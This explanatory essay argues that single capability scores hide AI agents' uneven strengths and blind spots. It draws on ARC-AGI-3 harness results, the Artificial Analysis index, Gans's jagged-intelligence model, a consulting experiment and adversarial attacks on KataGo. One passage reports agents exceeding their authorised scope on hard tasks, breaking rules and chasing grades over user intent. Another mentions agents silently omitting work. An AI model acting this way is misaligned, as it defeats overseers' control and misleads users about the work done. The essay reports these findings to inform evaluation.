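# Judging AI Agents by One Capability Score or by Their Breadth and Blind Spots

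## What a capability score says about an agent

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act. The model, the trained part, is a large neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. To repair a program or fill in a tax form, it also needs tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a program that passes its output to those tools and feeds the results back. That program is the scaffold, which many developers call a harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it sets which tools the model can use, what information carries over between requests, and how much of the earlier work remains available to the model.

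Comparisons of agents usually start with a single score. It may come from one benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or from an index that combines several benchmarks. The score reflects the whole system (model, scaffold, tools and settings), although announcements usually credit it to the model alone. The scaffold's effect is easiest to see where testers have run the same model on two scaffolds.

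### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, using a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. On the test's standard scaffold, it scored 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but not the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people needed on first seeing the game, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public try the games and used the median among those who finished each level. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level of every game in no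 more actions than the median finisher. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, partly because the baseline excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48%. When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* helps explain the missing 30 points. It examines the same kind of gap in the model's predecessor, which scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on the adapted one. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it condenses a long history where a simpler program would cut it off.

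OpenAI had run into the problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Fixing both raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng and colleagues then built a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check that program against the game so far, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this scaffold reached 95.35%. That score is slightly inflated because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the score rose from 13% to 95% without any change to the model's weights.

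The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, also affects the score, and the size of the effect depends on the scaffold. When ARC Prize varied the setting for GPT-6 Astra, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard scaffold and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

Both figures are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold because it compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its own products use, because those are the settings customers will encounter. A firm that plans to run Astra inside OpenAI's products should probably give more weight to the 100%. The standard result is more useful to a firm choosing between developers, and there Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, eleven points ahead of Astra. But the standard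 scaffold lowers some models' scores more than others. Faisal reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without, a drop of 48 points compared with Astra's 30.

Comparing scores from different test setups is misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the held-back games in July, using the standard scaffold. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the next model with a score of 99.9%. The like-for-like gain was 55 points, which is still very large, but comparing these two scores would put it at 92.

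### From tasks to a score

Behind any benchmark score lies a chain of decisions. Somebody picks the tasks, runs the agent on each of them a set number of times, grades the results and takes an average. The commonest rule for the last step is pass@1, the share of attempts in which the agent gets the task right at the first try. With *k* attempts in all, and *p*ᵢ equal to 1 if attempt *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails:

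pass@1 = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k*

Grading is simple when a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a repaired program. For essay-like answers, graders (often other language models) work through a checklist, and the rule for combining the checks can affect the score as much as the agent's work does. GDP.pdf, a benchmark in which models answer questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. An agent that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would score 95% with partial credit but about 52% under this all-or-nothing rule. Both rules are valid, and the strict one suits work in which one wrong figure spoils the document.

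When a task can't be graded with a checklist, judges compare two agents' work side by side and pick the better one. A statistical model then converts the wins and losses into an Elo rating, as used in chess. Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so they are hard to average with percentages.

### From scores to an index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is one of the most quoted figures when a new model comes out. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks in four categories, with each category given a quarter of the weight.

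| Category | Benchmark | What the agent or model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Business projects that span several weeks and thousands of files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office applications | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
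| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific tasks on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual recall, with credit for not making things up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions, half knowledge and half reasoning | 10% |

AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, which the company converts by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000, and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 200 Elo points thus adds 0.1 to the benchmark's score and 1.5 points to the index. Had the company divided by 1,000, the same gain would add 3 points, which equals Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra (65 to 62, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). That lead also depends on Fable's reasoning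 effort. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that the two models tie at 62 when Fable is set one notch below its maximum.

Both the choice of tests and their weights are judgements about what matters. The index mainly covers text tasks in English. Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and performance in other languages separately, and excludes its dedicated tests of legal drafting and health conversations from the total. An agent could improve a great deal at any of these without raising its score.

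The list of benchmarks also changes. Version 4.1.1, which is a few months older, had nine benchmarks too, but Artificial Analysis has since dropped five and replaced most of the other four with newer or harder versions. Its June score of 60 for Claude Fable 5 came from version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so that score and Fable 5.2's 65 in November come from different sets of tests. Benchmarkers have to replace tests once the best models get nearly full marks on them, but choosing the replacements is the hard part. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

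Models with the same average score can have different strengths. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the four category scores that are averaged into each model's total. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A model that scored 26 in all four would have the same total but twice the science score.

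### Four questions

Raschka's four figures are a small capability profile, which is a set of separate scores, one for each domain. A domain is a group of tasks that draw on similar knowledge or skills, such as law, coding or reading images. Depth is how well an agent performs within a domain. Breadth is the number of domains in which it reaches a stated level, so a claim about breadth means little without the level and the list of domains. For example, Mistral Large 4 covers all four domains if the level is 10 points, but only one if it is 35.

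With these terms it is possible to separate four things that people want to know when they look up a score.

Some capability scores measure how capable an agent is at its best. Researchers tracking the frontier want this measure, as do regulators worried about what an agent could do if misused. For both purposes, it is fair to use the best scaffold available and keep the best of several runs. Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is a score of this kind.

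A company that plans to give one agent work from every department needs breadth, and an agent's best score is poor evidence of it. GPT-6.2 Astra did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, but according to TecStudio, it scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents, no better than GPT-6 Astra, and came seventh on an index from Vals AI, another testing company.

An agent's pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt, doesn't show how consistently it succeeds. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task, while another always solves four-fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 80%. If the first agent gets five tries at each task and only the best one counts, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If all five must succeed, a rule known as pass^5, it succeeds 33% of the time. The second agent scores 80% under either rule.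 A buyer could find out which tasks the second agent fails and work around them, but the first agent could fail on any task.

An agent that can do a task may still do something else, such as exceed its permissions or pursue a high grade instead of what the user wanted. Mowshowitz credits GPT-6.2 Astra with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and lists working out what the user wants among the problems it finds hard. Developers mostly measure behaviour separately from capability. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule along the way, so behaviour slightly affects the Intelligence Index, and readers of the Index can't tell rule-breaking from a lack of skill.

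People disagree about how much one number can tell users with such different questions. One side holds that it captures most of what matters, since agents that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not fit every use, but calls it a more useful synthesis for comparing language models than any other metric. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges benchmarks by a different method, rates Astra level with Fable 5.2, close to where the Intelligence Index puts them. The other side holds that a single number conceals the failures that matter most, because an agent does its damage in the domain where it is weaker than its user expects. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that prominent people committed a fallacy of composition by taking what Astra's feats showed about a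 part to hold for the whole. After the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability behind it is. ARC Prize is nearly as cautious about its own test, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the work people want agents for lacks.

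## The argument against judging by one score

Suppose a test covers coding, writing, research, spreadsheets and reading scanned documents, and weights all five equally. Agent A scores 80 in every domain. Agent B scores 100 in coding, writing and research, 95 in spreadsheets and 5 in reading scans. Both average 80, so they tie in a ranking by average, although most buyers would want to know about B's low score in reading scans.

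The argument for telling them has four premises:

1. Agents with very different profiles can have the same average.
2. The tasks an agent meets in use come in different proportions from those in the test.
3. Strength in one domain often cannot make up for failure in another.
4. The average gives no warning of where the failures lie.

Evaluators should therefore report results by domain. The first premise is nearly a matter of arithmetic. The other premises are claims about the work people give to agents, and they hold better for some jobs than for others.

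### What an average rules out

An agent that scores 100 in four domains and zero in a fifth averages 80. With *n* domains, each scored from 0 to 100, only an average above 100(*n* − 1)/*n* guarantees that no domain score is zero. That threshold is 80 for five domains, 95 for twenty and 98 for fifty. So a test with more domains is broader, but its average guarantees less about any one of them.

B is an extreme example, and the arithmetic doesn't show how often real agents resemble it. Mistral Large 4 is a milder case, far stronger in knowledge work than in science. A total score can even rank entrants in the wrong order on the ability the test is meant to measure. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, studied a contest in which 23 teams entered agents in multiplayer games designed to test cooperation. They estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from how its results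 varied with the demands of the games. Some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries were more likely to score well where a game required no cooperation. The winner used a hard-coded strategy tailored to particular games. These were game-playing programs, so they are weak evidence about how lopsided today's general-purpose agents are.

Gains and losses can also cancel out when one model takes the same test twice. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the results with and without it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that the median change in the total score was under one percentage point across 32 model-benchmark pairings. In the median pairing, scores on individual questions moved by almost seven points on average. A stable total is therefore poor evidence that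 a model still gets the same questions right.

### When the work differs from the test

Suppose a firm spends 40% of its work on scans and 15% on each of the other four domains. An agent's predicted score there is the sum of its domain scores, each multiplied by that domain's share of the work. A still gets 80. B gets 15% of 395, its total in the other four domains, plus 40% of 5, its score on scans, which is about 61.

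A common objection to this argument is that an agent's weak domain may be irrelevant to the job. It often is. A firm that never handles scans would get 99 from B and 80 from A, so it should choose B, but the two averages of 80 don't show this either. If the other four domains share the rest of the work equally, B is the better choice whenever scans make up less than a fifth of the total.

Agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) found this in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* by using a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, law for 0.3%, and architecture and engineering for 0.7%, although at least 70% of the work in each of these fields is digital. However,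 employment is only a rough guide to what people ask agents to do, and the mismatch is smaller for any firm that mostly gives agents programming work.

The mix of work can also change after a firm has chosen its agent. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a worked example of a fleet of AI-controlled machines that operates under four sets of conditions. The share of work under the first set falls from 60% to 40%, while the share under the third rises from 5% to 20%. The fleet's average success rate falls from 96.2% to 94.25%, below the 95% its operator requires, though the machines and their software have not changed.

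In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) uses a model to show that a system's losses in use exceed its losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are those the system handles worst. B is an example. At the first firm, scans have 20 percentage points more weight than in the test, and B fails 95% of them, which lowers its score by 19 points. Spreadsheets have 5 percentage points less weight, and B fails 5% of those, which raises its score by a quarter of a point. The net loss of 18.75 points accounts for the whole drop from 80 to about 61.

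An earlier version of the model gives a reason to expect such bad matches. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes three main assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes randomly along the line, so answers to distant tasks tend to differ more.
- The AI knows the correct answers at scattered points. Between two of these points it estimates, by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next.
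- Users know how good the AI is overall but can't see which tasks lie near a known point.

For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*. This is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap. Its average over the gap is *X*/6, so the AI does worse in longer gaps, which also contain more tasks.

Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the longer one, so the average span under the walker's feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. An inspector who accepts an average span under 6 metres would approve the bridge based on the first average, but the second matters to the walker. Statisticians call this difference between the averages the inspection paradox.

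In general, a test that counts each gap once understates the average error in use by a factor of 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. If the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1 and users face twice the error that the test measures. Doubling the number of known points halves the error but leaves the factor unchanged. On the bridge, for example, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the 4-metre ones.

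This is theory, without measurements of any AI system, and the factor of two depends on Gans's assumptions, particularly that work is spread evenly along the line. If developers concentrate their training on what customers ask for most, the AI may be best at the busiest tasks, and a benchmark would then be too pessimistic. Gans is more careful in the later version, where the condition can go either way depending on an organisation's own tasks. An organisation can use that condition to decide what to check.

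Gans advises providers to report performance by task category, so that each organisation can reweight the results for its own use. A test that counts each gap once also gives a developer working to raise the score no particular reason to start with the worst gaps, because adding a known point anywhere improves the score by the same amount. For users, however, the benefit of splitting a gap in half grows with the square of the gap's length.

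Users can't reweight a single score to match their own work without the domain scores. A firm with 40% scans that knows only the average of 80 can tell just that its own figure lies between 60 and 85. Even with the domain scores, a firm needs to know its own mix of work, which many have probably never measured.

*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), a paper on geographical prediction, describes reweighting test results to match the tasks in use as a standard strategy in machine learning. It warns that direct estimates of the weights are often unstable when many features describe each task, and it matches a few broad summaries instead. The shares of a firm's work that fall in each of five domains, taken from its work logs, would be one such summary. Using them assumes that the firm's scans are about as hard to read as the ones in the test.

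### When strengths don't compensate

Anyone who uses a weighted average assumes compensability, meaning that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another, to a degree set by the weights. In the five-domain test, a point in writing counts as much as a point in reading scans, so B's combined 75-point advantage over A in the first four domains exactly offsets its 75-point deficit in the fifth.

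For some work, a single score describes an agent fairly. If a firm sends an agent thousands of small, unrelated tasks and can cheaply redo the failures, it cares about the number of successes, which an average with the right weights measures.

But suppose each job has five steps that must all succeed: read a scanned claim, look up the rules, enter the figures in a spreadsheet, run a script and write a letter. If we treat the scores as chances of success and the steps as independent, A completes the job about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and B about 5% (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 × 0.05). For a given average, the product of the five chances is highest when they are all equal, so no agent with an average of 80 can do better than A on this job under these assumptions.

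Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it mostly helps A. If A fails every step in one difficult fifth of the jobs and no steps in the rest, it completes 80% of all jobs. B can't exceed 5% under any assumption about independence, because every job requires it to read the scan. If the agents get two independent attempts at each step and a reliable way to tell which one worked, A completes 82% of jobs and B still completes only about 10%.

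Reynolds separates three questions that a total score conflates. The first is whether the domains share a common scale. Scoring law and mathematics from 0 to 100 doesn't show that five points represent the same improvement in both. The second is compensability, or whether a gain in one domain may offset a failure in another for the purpose at hand. The third is what Reynolds calls projectibility, or whether the result supports a particular claim about cases beyond those tested.

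In an invented example, a developer reports a model's high score on a legal-reasoning benchmark whose questions include all the materials needed to answer them. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario is considering an application that uses this model to search the firm's legal database and draft one-page memos for a lawyer to review. The group wants memos on whether termination clauses are enforceable and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The benchmark did not test whether the model could find current law, so the high score is weak support for either use.

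The group therefore tries the application on 200 past requests of each kind. A memo counts as defective if it cites a source that can't be found, cites a passage that doesn't support the point made, or omits an authority that governs the question. The group sets two conditions in advance. It must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective, and no reviewed memo may cite a source that can't be found. The group also repeats the trial with similar but irrelevant cases inserted near the top of the search results.

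| Request | Search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Dead citations after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | Ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause | Irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | Ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice | Irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 3 | Defeated |

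The second row is unresolved because two defects in 200 are still compatible with a true rate of 3.11%, just over the limit.

Pooling the two kinds of request would mislead the group whatever their proportions. With ordinary search results and equal numbers of each request, 4.75% of reviewed memos are defective, so the group would reject an application that is good enough for half of the requests. If nine requests in ten concerned termination clauses, the pooled rate would be about 1.35%, which looks safe even though one notice memo in eleven would be defective.

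Under the rule on dead citations, no number of good memos can offset a bad citation. Reynolds points out that such a rule is a choice about which errors the firm will tolerate, and that no benchmark can make that choice. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* keeps a weighted average but also requires a minimum level of reliability for each critical set of conditions. Some averages penalise weakness more heavily than the ordinary mean does, but somebody still has to decide how heavily.

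How far an agent's strengths should offset its weaknesses depends on how much harm its errors do. Gans compares two systems, one with the lower average error and the other with fewer extreme failures. If large errors do disproportionate harm, users should choose the first system when the stakes are below a certain level and the second when they are above it. The word "often" in the third premise is therefore justified. A marketing team and a hospital could reasonably choose different agents based on the same two profiles.

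### Knowing where to send help

A buyer who sees an average score of 80 can expect about one failure in five on tasks like those in the test, but can't tell from the score which tasks to check. With a human colleague, people usually guess from difficulty, presuming that someone who can write a good research report can also read a form. Anthis, Cha and colleagues note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that AI systems don't follow this pattern, because they fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find hard. In an experiment with 577 participants, they planted errors in AI-generated diagrams and found that people relied on the AI less after seeing more errors. Users can therefore learn from an AI's failures, but only from those they notice.

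The fourth premise is too strong if it means that an average gives no information about particular domains. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a high average is some evidence of ability in each domain, though weaker evidence for domains the benchmarks barely cover.

A more practical objection is that a weak domain doesn't have to matter if tools or people can cover it. Suppose the firm can assign one person, who never makes mistakes, to take over one domain in the five-step job. If that person reads the scans for B, B's success rate rises from 5% to 95%. A's rises only from 33% to 41%, whichever domain the person takes over. So B is much better than A if the person covers the right domain. But a firm that knows only the average has to guess which domain that is, and if it chooses at random, B's expected success rate is about 23%.

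Gans makes the same point more generally. A user who can see where the AI is reliable can use it only there, and will gain from it even if relying on it blindly would do more harm than good. In the bridge example, this means crossing the short spans and avoiding the long ones.

A tool is the simpler way to cover a weakness. If B gets a good text-recognition program, it is effectively a new agent, so the firm can retest it and replace the 5 with the new score. Human review is harder to assess because reviewers catch some errors more easily than others. In the invented legal example, review cuts defective termination memos from 38 to 1, but defective notice memos only from 52 to 18.

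Reynolds gives another invented case, in which reviewers catch 99% of fabricated citations. If the application omits an important precedent from a fifth of its memos, and reviewers don't run a fresh search, a fifth of the final memos are still defective. Better models can make this problem worse. Suppose that weak systems mostly invent citations, which are easy to catch, while strong ones mostly omit precedents, which nothing in the memo reveals. A catch rate averaged over all the systems will then overstate what review achieves for the systems with the highest benchmark scores.

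A real failure of roughly this kind occurred with legal research tools, which some vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because the tools searched authoritative databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. Those products are now old, so the figure may no longer apply, but it is still easy to make the mistake of inferring the quality of the finished work from a property of one component.

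Checking also takes time. In Gans's model, checking is most valuable when a system is almost good enough to use unchecked. A hopeless system isn't worth running, and a very reliable one makes too few errors to justify checking everything.

### How fine the domains should be

The case for reporting scores by domain is a strong argument against publishing only the average, but a developer can publish the average and the domain scores together. It is harder to decide which domains to report and how finely to divide them.

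Scores in different domains may not be comparable. Tešić and colleagues warn that a system with 30% in one domain and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second, because the questions there may simply be easier. B's 5 in reading scans could have meant that the scans were illegible, but A scored 80 on the same scans, so they were legible. A domain score is therefore most useful next to other agents' scores in the same domain.

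Each domain score is also an average, so the objections to the overall average apply to it too. If a fifth of the pages are handwritten, A could score 80 in reading scans by getting every typed page right and every handwritten page wrong. The Ontario lawyers would have learned little from a separate score for law, or even for employment law, because the difference that mattered was between two kinds of request within employment law. They learned what they needed from their own trial, and would have done so without any benchmark. For such a buyer, published domain scores mainly help to decide which agents are worth trying.

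Reynolds proposes that developers keep enough detail for someone to check the specific claim a later user wants to make. He doesn't conclude that they should publish everything, since raw results can be sensitive or proprietary, and secure access for auditors may work just as well.

Finer reporting also makes each figure less certain, unless the test includes more tasks. If an agent succeeds on 80% of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of its total score is about 1.8 points. If those tasks are split evenly into five domains, each domain score has a standard error of 4 points. With fifty domains of ten tasks each, the standard error is almost 13. A gap as large as B's would still be visible, but an agent that succeeds on 65% of tasks in one domain and 80% in the rest could easily be mistaken for one that performs equally well in all of them.

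## What counts as a blind spot and how one is found

A buyer who knows only that agent B averages 80 would probably trust it to read scanned documents, and it would fail on 95% of them. Reading scans is a blind spot for that buyer, but it would be a known weakness if the buyer had seen B's score of 5 in that domain.

A blind spot is a region of an agent's intended use where it fails and where its evaluators or users don't expect it to. Three numbers make this more exact. Let *s* be the agent's success rate in the region, *m* the lowest rate that is good enough for the job, and *e* the rate that a particular person expects. The region is a blind spot for that person when

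*s* < *m* ≤ *e*

If the job needs 70%, the first buyer has *s* = 5, *m* = 70 and *e* = 80. For the second buyer, *e* is 5 as well, so the condition fails.

A "region" has to mean a set of tasks that someone could pick out before seeing the results, such as handwritten pages or insurance claims above a certain amount. Otherwise every imperfect agent would have a blind spot, made up of whichever tasks it failed.

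A refusal differs from a blind spot because the user can see that the work isn't done and give it to someone else, though refusing still lowers an agent's score on most tests. Failed work in a blind spot often looks finished. An agent that silently leaves out the part it won't do and hands in the rest is therefore closer to having a blind spot than to refusing.

Evaluators also have blind spots, which affect what they think to test. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people believe their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to do.

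### Consultants who trusted a wrong answer

People can miss an AI's blind spot even in work they know well. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They ran it in 2023 with GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and released a first version of the paper that September.

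About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing and marketing a new shoe. GPT-4 had handled these tasks well in pretests. The other 373 got a business case that the team had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. They had to use a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to recommend which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. In both groups, the team randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

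On the shoe tasks, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, were 25.1% faster, and wrote better answers. The business case went differently:

| Business case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

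Accuracy fell by an average of 19 percentage points across the two AI groups. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager reading those reports would have had little reason to suspect the worse ones. Training appears to have lowered accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

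Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly. Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The business case was a blind spot for the consultants but not for the researchers, who had chosen it because GPT-4 failed at it.

A single task chosen to make GPT-4 fail can't show how common such tasks are in consulting. The experiment also measured people working with an AI, so the drop in accuracy reflects both GPT-4's errors and the consultants' readiness to accept them. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier. The finding about persuasive wrong answers seems more likely to last than the finding about this business case, but it too needs testing on current models.

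AI has become much more capable since 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, concludes that AI has overtaken documented expert performance on a broad range of well-specified tasks whose results can be checked. It still calls the frontier of AI capability jagged, or uneven across tasks, and lists reliability over long tasks and calibration (how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy) among the remaining human advantages.

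### Random failures and repeated ones

An agent that fails at random and one that always fails the same tasks can have the same pass@1, so a single run can't distinguish a blind spot from bad luck. Suppose agents C and D each succeed 90% of the time, but C fails at random and D always fails the same tenth of the tasks. If a tester runs every task eight times, C should succeed on all eight attempts for about 43% of the tasks (0.9⁸), while D will do so for 90%.

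C fails by chance, while D might have a blind spot. A tester can tell the two agents apart with the least testing by rerunning only the tasks they failed. In a test of 500 tasks, each agent fails about 50. On a second try, C would complete about 45 of its 50, and D would complete none. The tester should also reword the tasks slightly, because some agents repeat a mistake only when they get the exact same wording.

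Even D's failures count as a blind spot only if they share a feature that a user could recognise in advance. If all 50 involve handwriting, a firm can send handwritten pages to a person. If nothing connects them, the firm knows that a tenth of its jobs will fail but not which ones, so D is hardly better than C for planning. Most real agents probably fall between these two cases.

Repeatable failures can go unnoticed for several reasons, and each calls for a different kind of search. The tests may omit the whole domain. The failures may fall in a small part of a tested domain, where good results on the rest outweigh them. Or they may occur only in situations so unusual that people find them only by deliberately looking.

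### Weak subgroups in large tests

Take a test of 500 questions, ten of which involve handwritten forms. An agent that fails all ten loses 2 points compared with one that passes them all and is otherwise identical. At a score of 90%, the standard error of the total is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.3 points

so the usual 95% margin is about 2.6 points either way. A complete failure on handwriting is smaller than the noise in the score.

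A bigger test doesn't solve this. With 50,000 questions, 1,000 of them on handwriting, the standard error falls to 0.13 points and the loss is still 2 points. The tester knows precisely that the agent scores 88%, but can't tell that it would have scored 90% without the handwriting. The extra questions help only if somebody scores the handwritten ones separately.

Each separate score must be based on enough questions. Suppose the agent passes all ten handwriting questions. If its true failure rate is *q*, and the questions are independent and typical of the work, the chance of ten passes is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 26%, so ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. (A two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% error allowance between its two ends, would reach 31%.) To show at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5%,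 the agent must pass 59 questions in a row, or 299 to show that it is below 1%.

Small subgroups produce false alarms too. If a tester splits the 500 questions into fifty groups of ten, an agent that is equally good at everything and scores 90% will, on average, get 7 or fewer right in three or four of the groups by chance. The tester can check for this by writing new questions for the low-scoring groups and testing again. An agent with no real weakness in a group has a 93% chance of getting at least 8 of ten new questions right, while an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time there has almost no chance of doing so.

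Choosing the groups is harder. Testers can break results down only by features that somebody has recorded, and the feature that matters may not be one of them. If nobody labelled the forms as typed or handwritten, no table of subgroup scores will show the difference. Recording more features helps up to a point, but ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of questions in the test. Reading the failed tasks and guessing what they share is often a better start, provided the tester checks the guess on new tasks.

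### Failures that appear only under deliberate search

The best-documented blind spot in AI is in programs that play Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits, and a program with more visits per move searches further ahead. In 2022, KataGo at 4,096 visits per move was already much stronger than the best human players.

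Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. Their method had three main parts:

1. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team therefore had to be able to run the network, but did not use its internal settings.
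3. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. As the attacker started to win, the team moved it on to stronger versions and then gave those versions more search.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

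A second attacker, trained against the patched program, exploited a more serious weakness by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. This worked in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, and in 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes KataGo more than an hour per move on a good home computer. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

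The attacker was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the same trick without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for about three years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness before.

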